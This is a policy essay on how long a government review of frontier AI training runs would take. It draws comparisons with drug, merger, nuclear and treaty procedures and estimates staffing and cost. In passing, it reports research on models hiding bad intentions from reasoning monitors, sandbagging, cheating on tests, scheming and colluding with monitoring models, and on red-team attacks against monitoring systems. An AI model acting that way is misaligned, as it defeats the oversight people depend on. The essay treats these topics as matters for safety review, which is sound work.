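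A first drug trial usually involves a few volunteers and cautious doses, so few people suffer if the FDA misses a danger. A frontier run, by contrast, is the largest experiment its developer has ever attempted, and a stolen or uncontrollable model could harm people who never agreed to take part. An authority could make a frontier run more like a first drug trial by allowing only the first part of the run, up to a stated amount of compute, if it misses the deadline, and requiring explicit approval for the rest.

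The European Union has a version of the rule for trials in several countries. Under its Clinical Trials Regulation, one member state leads the scientific assessment and has 45 days to complete it, plus up to 31 more if it needs to question the company. The other countries then have five days to announce their decisions, and if one of them stays silent, the lead country's conclusion counts as its decision. They can reject a favourable conclusion only on limited grounds, such as concerns about the safety of participants.

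So a country that says nothing is still approving a trial that someone has at least assessed. The company faces a deadline too. Its application lapses if it doesn't answer a question within the time it is given, which is at most 12 days. For most trials, the whole process takes 60 to 106 days.

American merger law uses a waiting period instead of a licence. Companies planning a large merger notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then normally wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies may merge. In about 2% of cases, the government makes a "second request" for documents, and the wait then ends 30 days after both companies comply. To block the merger after that, the government has to go to court.

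Merger review is quick because the agencies make second requests in only a small share of cases, which lets them clear ordinary mergers and concentrate on the few that worry them. An AI authority would have few ordinary cases to clear, since each leading developer would produce perhaps two or three base models a year.

### Working the clock

Each of these systems gives someone a reason to manipulate the deadline. Reviewers can call an application incomplete, as Kelsey did for good reasons, or stop the clock by sending a question. The European Medicines Agency has 210 days to assess a new medicine, not counting the time the company spends preparing answers. A reviewer who is running late could send another question to gain time.

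Withdrawing and refiling can help both the companies and the agency. In a merger case, the buyer can withdraw its notice and refile it within two business days without paying a second fee, which gives officials another 30 days. Companies do this willingly when they think the extra time will let them avoid a second request. Agencies also negotiate agreements in which the companies promise not to merge before a certain date, so the two sides can agree to a review longer than the legal limit.

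Under the Clean Water Act, a state has at most one year to act on a request to certify that a project meets water quality standards. If it does not act, it loses its right to decide. The power company PacifiCorp, seeking certification for dams on the Klamath River, agreed with California and Oregon to withdraw and resubmit its request every year, and did so for more than a decade. PacifiCorp was content to wait, but a tribe living downstream sued. In 2019, a federal appeals court held in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* that the states had given up their right to decide.

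AI developers would rarely want to wait like that. Under deemed approval, they would have more reason to file an unfinished application early and keep the reviewers busy until time ran out. NuScale gave the NRC's auditors more than two million pages, for legitimate reasons, and merger cases can involve similar quantities. Since the final 30 days of a merger review begin only when the companies have complied with the government's request for information, they have an incentive to hand over everything quickly and leave the government to find what matters. An AI developer could have its own models write thousands of pages of safety analysis in an afternoon. Reviewers could use AI to read them, but someone would still have to check whether the underlying experiments were sound.

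The EU trials rule limits most of these tactics by capping the extra time for questions and making the application lapse if the company is slow to answer. A training authority could also require reviewers to send all their questions by a fixed date, with exceptions only for new evidence, and restart the whole period if the developer substantially changed its planned run. A panel outside the review team would have to settle disputes about what was complete or new, since otherwise each side would be judging its own claims.

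### Release by default

De Mooy wants frontier model reviews to have a maximum length, after which the developer may release the model. If the government wished to restrict it for longer, it would have to name the law that allows this and state its grounds. A review could end in only five ways:

- permission to proceed;
- permission with conditions;
- limited deployment;
- a delay of fixed length while more evidence arrives;
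- a restriction under a named legal power.

Each would need a written explanation tied to published standards. De Mooy accepts that the government has good reason to review powerful models before release, but objects to a process that depends on relationships and politics. If release were the default, the government could no longer hold a model indefinitely without saying why. The reviews of summer 2026 support this part of the argument, as neither Anthropic nor OpenAI knew in advance when it could proceed.

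The case for automatic approval is weaker when a mistake is permanent. If a developer releases a model through its own website, the government can still have it withdrawn, as it did with Fable 5. If the developer publishes the weights, people will keep copies whatever officials decide later. Training falls between these. The authority can stop a run and have the developer lock away or delete what it has produced, but it can't undo a theft that has already happened. Stopping halfway also wastes computing time that an earlier refusal would have saved, so officials may hesitate to do it.

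De Mooy's proposal also assumes that the government has a legal power it can use when the deadline passes. No American law now clearly gives it such a power over training runs.

### Emergency orders that expire

The FRONTIER Act would create such a power. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, one House member was still pushing for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

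The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires no licence. Developers may train and release models unless the Secretary of Commerce orders them to stop because of an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. An order can cover development and internal use as well as release.

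The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary judgment. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on current facts.

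The two orders could together stop a model's development for 135 days without being renewed, longer than the three to four months that outsiders estimate the largest training runs take. The interventions of June 2026 lasted 18 and 12 days, so both would have fit within a provisional order.

Developers could use the deadlines tactically here too. A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order must wait for that decision and is valid only if the provisional order is still in force. If the developer asked on the tenth day and the hearing and decision took the full 30, the Secretary would have five days left to issue the final order. If the Secretary missed that window, starting again would require materially different facts. Commerce could avoid the problem by deciding faster, but it would have to do so while preparing a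 technical case against one of the world's best-funded companies.

The bill also gives the government advantages. The department that issues the order would also conduct the hearing, although it would have to show adequate evidence. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review the order until it became final, and even then the developer would have to obey it unless a judge suspended it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation, with each day counting separately. But this section would become the executive branch's only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could no longer use export controls on that ground.

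The bill leaves a gap at the start of a run if it is used in place of a training licence. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A court might read this to mean that an order can't cover a new model until training has passed the threshold. The Secretary would also have to show an imminent risk from a model that nobody had tested. An authority that relied on this power alone would probably act only after a run had produced something alarming.

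### Film censors and free speech

American free-speech law could make it hard to defend a rule that makes developers wait indefinitely for approval. Courts are suspicious of rules that require official permission before someone may speak, which they call prior restraints. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how this would apply to licences for AI models and concludes that courts would probably allow a licensing system with clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and the burden on the government to justify a refusal.

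The promptness requirement comes from film censorship cases. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a censor must bear the burden of proof, that any restraint before a judge rules must be as short as possible, and that the judge must rule promptly. The U.S. Supreme Court (1968) later rejected the process under Chicago's film ordinance, which took 50 to 57 days and offered no prompt court decision. A four-month review of a training run would take more than twice as long.

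The rules for business licences are somewhat less strict. When Dallas licensed sex shops and similar businesses, the Supreme Court required only two of the three Freedman safeguards, according to MTSU's *FW/PBS, Inc. v. City of Dallas*, but one of the two was a brief and specified period for the decision. A court might also accept that testing a frontier model takes longer than watching a film, which was all Chicago's censors had to do.

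These cases may well not apply to training at all. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which nobody reads as a message. Requiring a licence to run a computation wouldn't stop anyone from publishing the algorithm behind it, so the speech argument is stronger against limits on releasing a model than against limits on training one. Courts have not settled the question, and a legislature could reduce the legal risk by writing a firm deadline and quick access to a judge into the law, which would concede little. Having to put the burden of proof on the government as well would be a bigger concession, because reviewers could no longer refuse a run merely because the developer had failed to show that it was safe.

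### Default rules among many states

In an international authority, the default would also determine which governments could block a run by doing nothing. If every run needed a majority vote, a group of states could hold up a rival's developers by asking for more information or staying away. If runs went ahead unless a majority objected, governments could protect their own companies by preventing a majority from forming.

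Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the treaty. The inspection goes ahead by default unless three-quarters of the treaty's Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The inspected state can negotiate over which parts of the site inspectors may see, but it must let them inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

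States can't prevent an inspection by stalling, because it goes ahead unless it is blocked in time. An AI treaty could copy this by letting technical staff make the first decision on a training run, which would stand unless a large majority of governments overturned it within a day or two. The same rule would apply to approvals and refusals, so no single country could block an approved run or save a refused one by stalling. However, the United States and China would both have to accept that decisions might go against them, and a government that regards AI as vital to its security might simply ignore a refusal.

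The chemical weapons rule offers little evidence on that point because no state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, even when governments openly accused each other of violations.

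## When do fast tracks save time without weakening the review?

A legislature can keep its normal deadline and add a fast track, with a shorter deadline or fewer required documents for applications that meet stated conditions. Some fast tracks save time by cutting out waiting and repeated work. Those that give reviewers less evidence, or fewer hours to study it, carry more risk.

### Moving up the queue

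FDA priority review requires the same evidence as standard review but brings the decision forward by four months. Europe's equivalent for medicines, accelerated assessment, saves more time. It averaged 230 days between 2015 and 2021, compared with 412 for standard assessment, according to *European priority review vouchers for neglected disease product development*.

Regulators spent only 49 fewer days on the accelerated applications, and the final authorisation step was 17 days shorter. The other 116 days saved came from shorter clock stops while companies answered questions. Companies on the fast track must have answered faster or had fewer questions. If that is because their applications were better to begin with, the fast track itself accounts for less of the time saved.

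In June 2025, the FDA introduced a much more ambitious fast track for drugs that serve a national priority, such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. Its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* aims to review these drugs in one to two months. Companies submit material early, and reviewers discuss their findings with a council of senior officials. The legal standard for approval stays the same.

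The review time for Foundayo, Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill, depends heavily on when the count starts. According to FDA's *Action marks the fastest approval of an NME since 2002* (2026), the agency approved it on 1 April, 50 days after filing. But the FDA normally sets its goal date 12 months after a new drug's application arrives, and Foundayo's was 20 January 2027, so the application probably arrived around 20 January 2026, 71 days before approval. A shortened completeness check may explain the difference. The FDA also plans for about 60 days of preliminary submissions, and Lilly had received its voucher 146 days before the approval. Even so, Foundayo was approved 294 days before its goal date.

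CSPI (2026), a consumer group that opposes the FDA's National Priority Voucher programme, calculated that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the voucher announcements. One of those drugs got its voucher three days before approval, when its review must have been nearly finished. Without that drug, the average was 119 days. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that by November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, several of them at least eight months early.

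The programme was less successful with bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for a rare disease that makes sunlight painful. The FDA rejected it after four months, for a reason it already knew when it awarded the voucher, according to BioSpace's *Disc’s FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner’s Vouchers*. The trial had measured only a substitute for the benefit to patients. The reviewers had asked for more time, and CSPI cites press reports that the FDA's dermatology division had to work exclusively on this drug. When an agency moves one application up the queue without adding staff, other applicants wait longer.

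Martin Makary, the commissioner who started the programme, credited its speed to "cutting idle time" and staying in constant contact with companies. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. If Makary is right, the reviews could be faster without being worse, but the first approval is less than a year old, so there is little safety evidence yet. Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim, whose research CSPI cites, found that among drugs approved between 1997 and 2014, those that had used older fast tracks later had a 38% higher rate of safety changes to their labels. Haste is only one possible reason, since fast-track drugs often treat serious diseases and some reach the market with less evidence.

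The choice of drugs was also controversial. The FDA had picked 18 of the 22 before it published its guide to selecting them, and ten came from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. Congress never wrote the programme into law. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May, and Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, though the health department denies this. Companies would find it hard to plan around a fast track that depends so heavily on one official.

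Congress has created other vouchers that companies can sell. A company can earn one by developing a drug for a rare childhood disease, for example, and the buyer can use it to get priority review for a different drug. Recent prices have reached $150 million, according to BioSpace. In 2016, FDA officials told GAO that the extra priority reviews made it harder for the agency to set its priorities by public health need.

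Fast tracks can also become the normal route. In 2025, 33 of the 46 novel drugs approved by the FDA's main drug centre used at least one of its four established expedited programmes, according to the agency's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). Fast-track review has remained rare in Europe. Pink Sheet's *38 Versus Just 2* reports that between August 2024 and August 2025, about 63% of novel drugs approved in the United States had an expedited review, compared with about 4% in the EU.

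### Reviewing evidence as it arrives

After a drug trial ends, the company often needs several months to prepare the full application. Under rolling review, it can submit each section as soon as that section is finished. The FDA's Real-Time Oncology Review, which began in 2018 for cancer drugs, also accepts unfinished sections, as FDA staff explained at a panel described in *Meeting report*. Reviewers can start on the main results while the company is still writing the rest.

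*US Food and Drug Administration Review Time of Supplemental New Indication Approvals* (Dhodapkar, Ross and Ramachandran, 2023) compared review times for new uses of drugs already on the market. The median review took three months under the real-time programme and six under ordinary priority review. But only 12 approvals in the sample had used the programme, and the FDA meant it for promising drugs with straightforward trials, so some of those reviews might have been quick anyway.

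The saving was smaller for entirely new drugs. The first ten took an average of 7.15 months from submission of the last part of the application to approval, or six months excluding one drug delayed by pandemic travel restrictions, according to *Maximizing Regulatory Review Efficiency*. The goal for priority drugs is eight months. All ten also had priority review, so the fast track's effect is hard to separate from that of priority review.

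A rolling review can last longer than other reviews and still finish first, as happened with the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine. *A scoping review of authorisation pathway for COVID-19 vaccines among selected countries* reports that Britain's review lasted 62 days, from 1 October to 2 December 2020, while the American review lasted 21 days and ended on 11 December. Britain finished nine days earlier because it started before the file was complete. The EU's official review also took 21 days, but its regulators had been examining data for weeks before the formal application. A developer with a cluster of chips ready cares about the date of the decision, so an AI authority should publish when it received the first and last parts of each application, as well as the official review time.

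Rolling review doesn't have to weaken the evidence, although reviewers may have to redo some work if later results change their conclusions. In practice, the FDA often combined it with less direct evidence. *Premarket Evidence and Postmarketing Requirements for Real-Time Oncology Review Indication Approvals* (Mooghali, Mohammad and colleagues, 2024) examined 61 ordinary approvals that had gone through the programme. In 33 of them, the main trials had measured only surrogates, which are indirect signs such as tumour shrinkage. For 32 of those 33, the FDA required no later study to confirm that patients benefited.

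### Approving reusable parts once

Nuclear regulators can approve parts of an application in advance. A company can have a reactor design certified, get an early site permit, or submit a topical report on a single technical question, such as how a fuel behaves. Later applications can rely on these approvals, so reviewers don't have to repeat the work. Reusing earlier work helped make the safety review of Hermes 2 eight months shorter than that of the original Hermes.

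The early approvals can themselves be slow. The Tennessee Valley Authority applied for its Clinch River site permit in May 2016 and got it in December 2019. But it did not apply to build a reactor there until 2025, so the review did not delay construction.

Companies lose much of the benefit of having a part approved in advance if they keep changing it. The NRC certified Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor in January 2006, and Westinghouse soon asked for changes. When Southern Company applied in March 2008 to build two of these reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, the revised design was still under review. The NRC certified it in December 2011 and licensed the plant two months later, almost four years after the application.

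### Reviewing only what changed

Most new medical devices that need FDA review reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time the company spends answering questions. Full approval for a high-risk device has a 180-day limit and normally requires trials, so 510(k) saves about three months of review and sometimes years of research.

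After many comparisons, a device can end up very different from the one at the start of the chain. In 2005, the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, a metal hip implant, without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. Researchers traced the implant's chain of comparisons through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades, including some that surgeons had long abandoned. Each comparison may have seemed reasonable, but nobody had tested the final combination in patients before it went on sale.

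AI-enabled devices create a different problem, because their makers want to update them often. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what might go wrong. It can then make those changes without applying again. For example, a company might use images from a new scanner to retrain software that reads X-rays, provided that accuracy stays above an agreed level. Each change covered by the plan can avoid a 90-day review.

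The law also limits drift by requiring any comparison for a later device to use the version that the FDA reviewed, rather than one the company has since modified under a plan. These plans work only for changes whose effects the manufacturer can predict and test for.

### Accepting weaker evidence first

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. For cancer uses approved this way up to 2017 and later confirmed, the median time from approval to confirmation was 3.4 years. This is roughly how much time the programme saved, and it is far more than faster reading of applications could save.

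Confirmatory trials often run late. In 2022, the health department's inspector general found that 104 accelerated approvals still had unfinished trials, and about a third of these were past their planned completion dates. Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, got accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw the drug until 2023. In December 2022, Congress authorized the agency to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

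In a public health emergency, the FDA can authorise a product before it meets the standard for a full licence. The Pfizer vaccine's emergency authorisation took 21 days and its later full licence took 97, according to *Regulatory agilities impacting review timelines for Pfizer/BioNTech’s BNT162b2 mRNA COVID-19 vaccine*. The emergency authorisation relied on less follow-up than the full licence, but more than 40,000 people had already taken part in the trial.

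*Comparison between European Medicines Agency and US Food and Drug Administration* reports that by the end of February 2022, the FDA had converted only three of its emergency authorisations for COVID-19 products into standard approvals, and the EU had converted none of its seven conditional ones. Temporary approvals can easily last longer than planned, though this doesn't prove neglect, because the oldest of these were less than two years old.

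### Which methods suit training applications

Priority in a queue would save AI developers little time, because with so few applications there should be hardly any queue. It could also do harm. If officials gave one developer a faster review than rivals only a few months behind it, they might decide who led the industry, and companies would lobby hard for faster reviews.

A standing file on each developer seems more promising. It would cover things that change slowly, such as how the company protects model weights from theft, who can stop a run, how staff monitor it and how the company has handled past incidents. The authority could inspect all this once a year, and each application would report only what had changed since. One thorough review would then cover two or three training runs. The file would have to expire, and the authority should reopen the relevant part after a serious security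 breach or when the developer adds a new data centre. A developer that kept revising its security plan during a review would run into the same problem as Vogtle.

Rolling review could shorten the delay further. Suppose a review takes four months: two for the site, security and training plan, and two for tests of the previous model. If the review can't start until the test results are available, and the next run could otherwise start three months after that, the review delays the run by a month. If the authority reviews everything else beforehand, it needs only two months after the results arrive, and there is no delay. If the next run could start just one month after the results, rolling review would cut the delay from three months to one.

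Meetings before the application would help both sides agree on which tests are needed. They would also move some of the review to a time when the developer's chips are still in use or on order. But officials could turn these meetings into a review without a deadline by repeatedly telling the developer that it was not quite ready to file. A developer should therefore have the right to file whenever it likes, even if it risks a refusal.

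A change plan could solve much of the problem of licensing post-training. One licence could cover a base model and a series of post-training runs described in the plan, with a compute limit and agreed tests after each run. If a model did better on a dangerous task than the developer had forecast, the plan would no longer apply and the developer would need a new review. At its pace in the second half of 2026, Anthropic might need two or three full licences a year instead of 14 to 17.

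An authority could also accept weaker evidence for the first part of a run and require stronger evidence before the developer continued. The developer would then have a stronger incentive to produce that evidence than a drug company has under accelerated approval. The maker of Makena could keep selling its drug while the trial dragged on, whereas a developer would have to deliver its results to finish training. The arrangement would be safe only if the model was unlikely to become dangerous before the first checkpoint.

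### When the last run is a poor guide

Comparing a new run with the last approved one works well for things that reviewers can list, such as the chips, the site, the staff with access and the monitoring software, but much less well for the model's abilities. If the previous model failed every test of whether it could help make a biological weapon, that is weak evidence that a successor its developer designed to be better at biology would fail them too.

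Training inputs can also look similar when the results are very different, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. A reviewer who compared only their pretraining might have put o3 on the fast track. To catch Anthropic's Mythos before training, a reviewer would have had to forecast its skill at finding security holes, and a list of changes to the training plan might not have been enough to do that.

Small differences also add up, as they did with the hip implant. Suppose the fast track accepts any run that uses at most twice the compute of the last approved run. A developer that trains five base models in two years could reach 32 times the original compute without a full review. To prevent this, the authority could compare each run with the last one that had a full review, much as the device law does, and require another full review once the total change passed a set limit.

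A mistake in the first review could affect every approval based on it. If a later application had relied on Fable 5's original safeguards, the discovery of the jailbreak should have reopened that application too. Device regulation is weak here because a manufacturer's voluntary recall does not by itself stop other companies from using the recalled device as a comparison. An AI authority would need to record which approvals depended on which earlier findings.

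A light review is safest for training runs meant to match models that other companies have already released, because the new models' likely abilities are better known. Even then, the new developer's security and safeguards could be worse. The leading company would benefit least, since it has no more capable model to compare its next one with. Its applications would still need the full review, while its closest competitors could use the faster route and catch up.

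## How long would a meaningful review of a training application take?

A review is meaningful if it could change the decision. The reviewers need the power to refuse a run or attach conditions to it. There must also be some finding that would make them use that power, and they need a realistic chance of making that finding before the decision is due.

Neither the US government nor AI companies have to act on findings from CAISI, the government's testing centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline in June, but that the results had little influence on what happened. A longer test would therefore probably have made no difference.

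An authority with real power could still spend months on questions that don't affect the decision. To avoid this, it could write down in advance which results in each part of the review would lead it to refuse the application. This is fairly easy for security. For example, if hired testers can copy the developer's model weights, the run should wait. It is much harder for the capability forecast, because governments have not agreed how capable a model must be before training it is too dangerous to allow.

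### What outside reviewers have managed

Before a run could start, an international authority would have to check that the application was complete, inspect the developer's security, examine the forecast of the model's capabilities, question the developer about its safety plan, consult the member states, and write a decision with reasons. Nobody has published a review that did all this for a training run. But outsiders have done similar work on security, forecasts and safety plans, and some have published how long it took.

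The published examples of security reviews are short and narrow. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later ran a three-week exercise at OpenAI and found weaknesses in its monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A licensing inspection would also have to cover the data centre, the staff with access to it and the defences against foreign spies, so it would take at least three weeks of one person's time.

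The closest thing to scrutiny of a capability forecast is METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny, the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks. That is about 28 reviewer-weeks, where a reviewer-week is one person working full-time for a week. The study covered one question about one company. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. An authority with legal powers could have insisted on that check.

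A forecast review could be shorter if it mainly involved testing the developer's previous model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most such evaluations.

Review times are best documented for safety plans, with three published reviews of similar documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. Anthropic had argued in the report that its Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR's staff read the unredacted draft, sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, and interviewed an employee who had not seen the company's answers.

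In one of those answers, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep bad intentions out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. By the end, METR's list of significant issues had shrunk from six to three.

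The next review of this kind was much quicker. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared its draft report on Opus 4.6 with METR on 11 February. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points, returned a draft review after two weeks and finished on 4 March, three weeks after it began. The review was probably quicker partly because METR already knew the company and the two reports had a similar structure.

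The third review had more people but less access. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Six people each worked on the review for about a day a week over three months, or about 16 reviewer-weeks in total. DeepMind had assumed that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed out that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 without any stealth. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model.

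None of these reviews stopped a model. They show that outsiders can find real faults in a developer's argument within weeks, and that the developer may then change the argument. They are much weaker evidence that such findings would change a decision worth billions of dollars.

### Seven weeks, twelve weeks or twenty-three

In the tables below, "s" marks a figure from these reviews or the EU code, and "a" marks an assumption. The assumptions are round guesses, and an experienced reviewer might reasonably halve or double any of them. The first table gives calendar weeks.

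| Task | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | 1 a | 1 a | 2 a |
| Security inspection | 3 s | 4 a | 8 a |
| Capability forecast | 4 s | 6 a | 11 s |
| Safety plan | 3 s | 6 a | 10 s |
| Consultation among member states | 1 a | 3 a | 6 a |
| Reasoned decision | 1 a | 2 a | 4 a |
| **Total, one task after another** | 13 | 22 | 41 |
| **Total, with security, forecast and safety plan in parallel** | 7 | 12 | 23 |

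The second table gives reviewer-weeks, which are the same whether the tasks run in parallel or not.

| Task | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | 1 a | 2 a | 4 a |
| Security inspection | 3 s | 12 a | 24 a |
| Capability forecast | 6 a | 16 a | 28 s |
| Safety plan | 6 a | 16 s | 32 a |
| Consultation among member states | 2 a | 6 a | 16 a |
| Reasoned decision | 2 a | 8 a | 16 a |
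| **Total** | 20 | 60 | 120 |

Different specialists would review security, the forecast and the safety plan, so these reviews could run at the same time. The completeness check has to come before them, and the decision has to come after. Consultation could overlap with the technical work if governments saw early drafts, but they might then spend time on findings that later changed.

In the middle case, the review takes 12 weeks. If a developer can file one to three months before its run could otherwise start, the review delays the run by zero to about 8 weeks. In the high case, the delay is roughly 10 to 19 weeks.

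A standing security file would allow the security inspection to happen early. In the middle case, this would free staff but wouldn't bring the decision forward, because the inspection takes four weeks while the forecast and safety plan take six. Starting early on the forecast and safety plan would help more, but much of that work depends on tests of the previous model.

These estimates also assume that the developer answers questions within days. If reviewers finished the technical work and then asked for a four-week training experiment, the middle case would grow from 12 to 16 weeks. If the law stopped the clock during the experiment, the official review time would still be 12 weeks.

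All these figures are small compared with those for reactor reviews. Sixty reviewer-weeks are about 2,400 hours, and the NRC's average design certification took about 75 times as many. This is partly because an AI reviewer has few established calculations to check. As the methods improve, a thorough review might take more work.

### How many reviewers?

If ten developers each file three applications a year and each application takes 60 reviewer-weeks, the authority has 1,800 reviewer-weeks of work a year. If each reviewer spends 44 weeks a year on applications, the authority needs about 41 reviewers. It would need about 14 under the low estimate of time per application and about 82 under the high one. If post-training also required full licences and each developer filed eight applications a year, the authority would need 109 reviewers under the 60-week estimate.

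The number of developers, the number of applications and the 44 weeks are assumptions too. Forty-one reviewers would be too few in practice, because they could finish 30 applications a year only if they never ran out of work. When several applications arrived together, some would have to wait. In a quiet month reviewers would have nothing to do, and they could not make up that time.

The simplest model of a queue has a single team that takes applications one at a time. Applications arrive at random and some need more work than others. The average time from filing to decision, in years, is then

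1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where both are numbers of applications per year. With capacity for 36 applications, 30 arrivals give an average of one-sixth of a year, or two months. With 33 arrivals the average is four months, so 10% more applications double the time. With 35 it is a year, and with 36 the queue grows without limit.

A single team reviewing one application at a time would have to finish each in about ten days to complete 36 a year. A more realistic authority might have nine teams that each take 13 weeks per application, which gives the same total capacity. Under the Erlang C formula, the standard one for queues served by several teams, the average wait for a free team would be about four weeks with 30 applications a year and about 13 weeks with 33. Adding the 13-week review gives totals of about 17 and 26 weeks.

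The authority could avoid much of this waiting by having developers book a review slot in advance. Developers know months ahead roughly when they will want to start a run, so their applications need not arrive at random. Bookings would help less if several companies wanted the same month and none would take a later one.

The authority would need about 49 reviewers to have capacity for 36 applications a year, but the reviewers are not interchangeable. Security makes up a fifth of the work in the middle estimate, so about ten would be security inspectors. If two of them left for better-paid jobs, the authority could inspect fewer than 30 developers' plans a year, and a queue would build up no matter how many forecasting experts it had.

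### What $15 million buys

IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, 41 reviewers would cost $14.4 million a year and 49 would cost $17.2 million. IFP's allowances for support staff, other overheads, contractors and computing would bring the total for an authority with 49 reviewers to about $25 million a year.

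CAISI's total budget for fiscal year 2026 was about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The White House requested $27 million for 2027. According to Transformer, a House bill would authorise only $20 million because of a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

Several proposals would give CAISI much more money. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, and FedScoop reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who helped write it, thinks CAISI probably needs close to that every year. Sexton (2026) also asks for at least $100 million in *Check Before Launch*, arguing that the present budget is too small for CAISI to assess models systematically. IFP arrives at $84 million by costing CAISI's tasks one by one.

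An annual budget of $100 million would pay for the 49-reviewer authority about four times over. But these proposals also cover a lot of other work, including building new tests, studying foreign models and writing standards. The UK's AI Security Institute, which also doesn't license anything, has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

All these sums are small compared with what developers spend on computing, and hiring may be a harder problem than funding. IFP bases its estimate on the top of the ordinary federal pay scale but says that senior researchers would have to be paid more. Most of the people best able to judge a frontier training plan work for the companies that would be applying.

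### Help from AI

Reviewers already use AI for some of this work. When METR tested GPT-5, an AI read through the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped the testers conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and the AI also caught many cases of cheating.

AI would probably save an authority more staff than time. If it halved the work and time needed for the forecast and the safety plan, the middle estimate would fall from 60 reviewer-weeks to 44, and the basic requirement from 41 reviewers to 30. But the calendar time would fall only from twelve weeks to ten, because the security inspection would still take four. Even if AI finished the forecast and the safety plan in an afternoon, the total would stay at ten weeks. AI could speed up parts of the inspection too, but the consultation and the decision would still take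 five weeks unless governments were willing to decide faster.

Reviewers who rely on AI also need to know whether they can trust it. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR recommended using several different models for important checks, ideally with people verifying their judgements, because a single model might miss something important or collude with the model it was checking. Anthropic had tested for collusion by checking whether Opus 4.6 would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Anthropic saw nothing worrying, but it had mostly used an earlier Claude model to grade the results, and METR thought that models could recognise such tests as artificial.

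An authority that used AI to review applications would have trouble choosing a model, because the most capable ones belong to the applicants. If it used Anthropic's model to review Anthropic's application, outsiders would doubt the result. Anthropic would also want proof that its secrets could not reach a rival if the authority used OpenAI's model instead. The authority could run a model with published weights on its own computers, but that model would be weaker.

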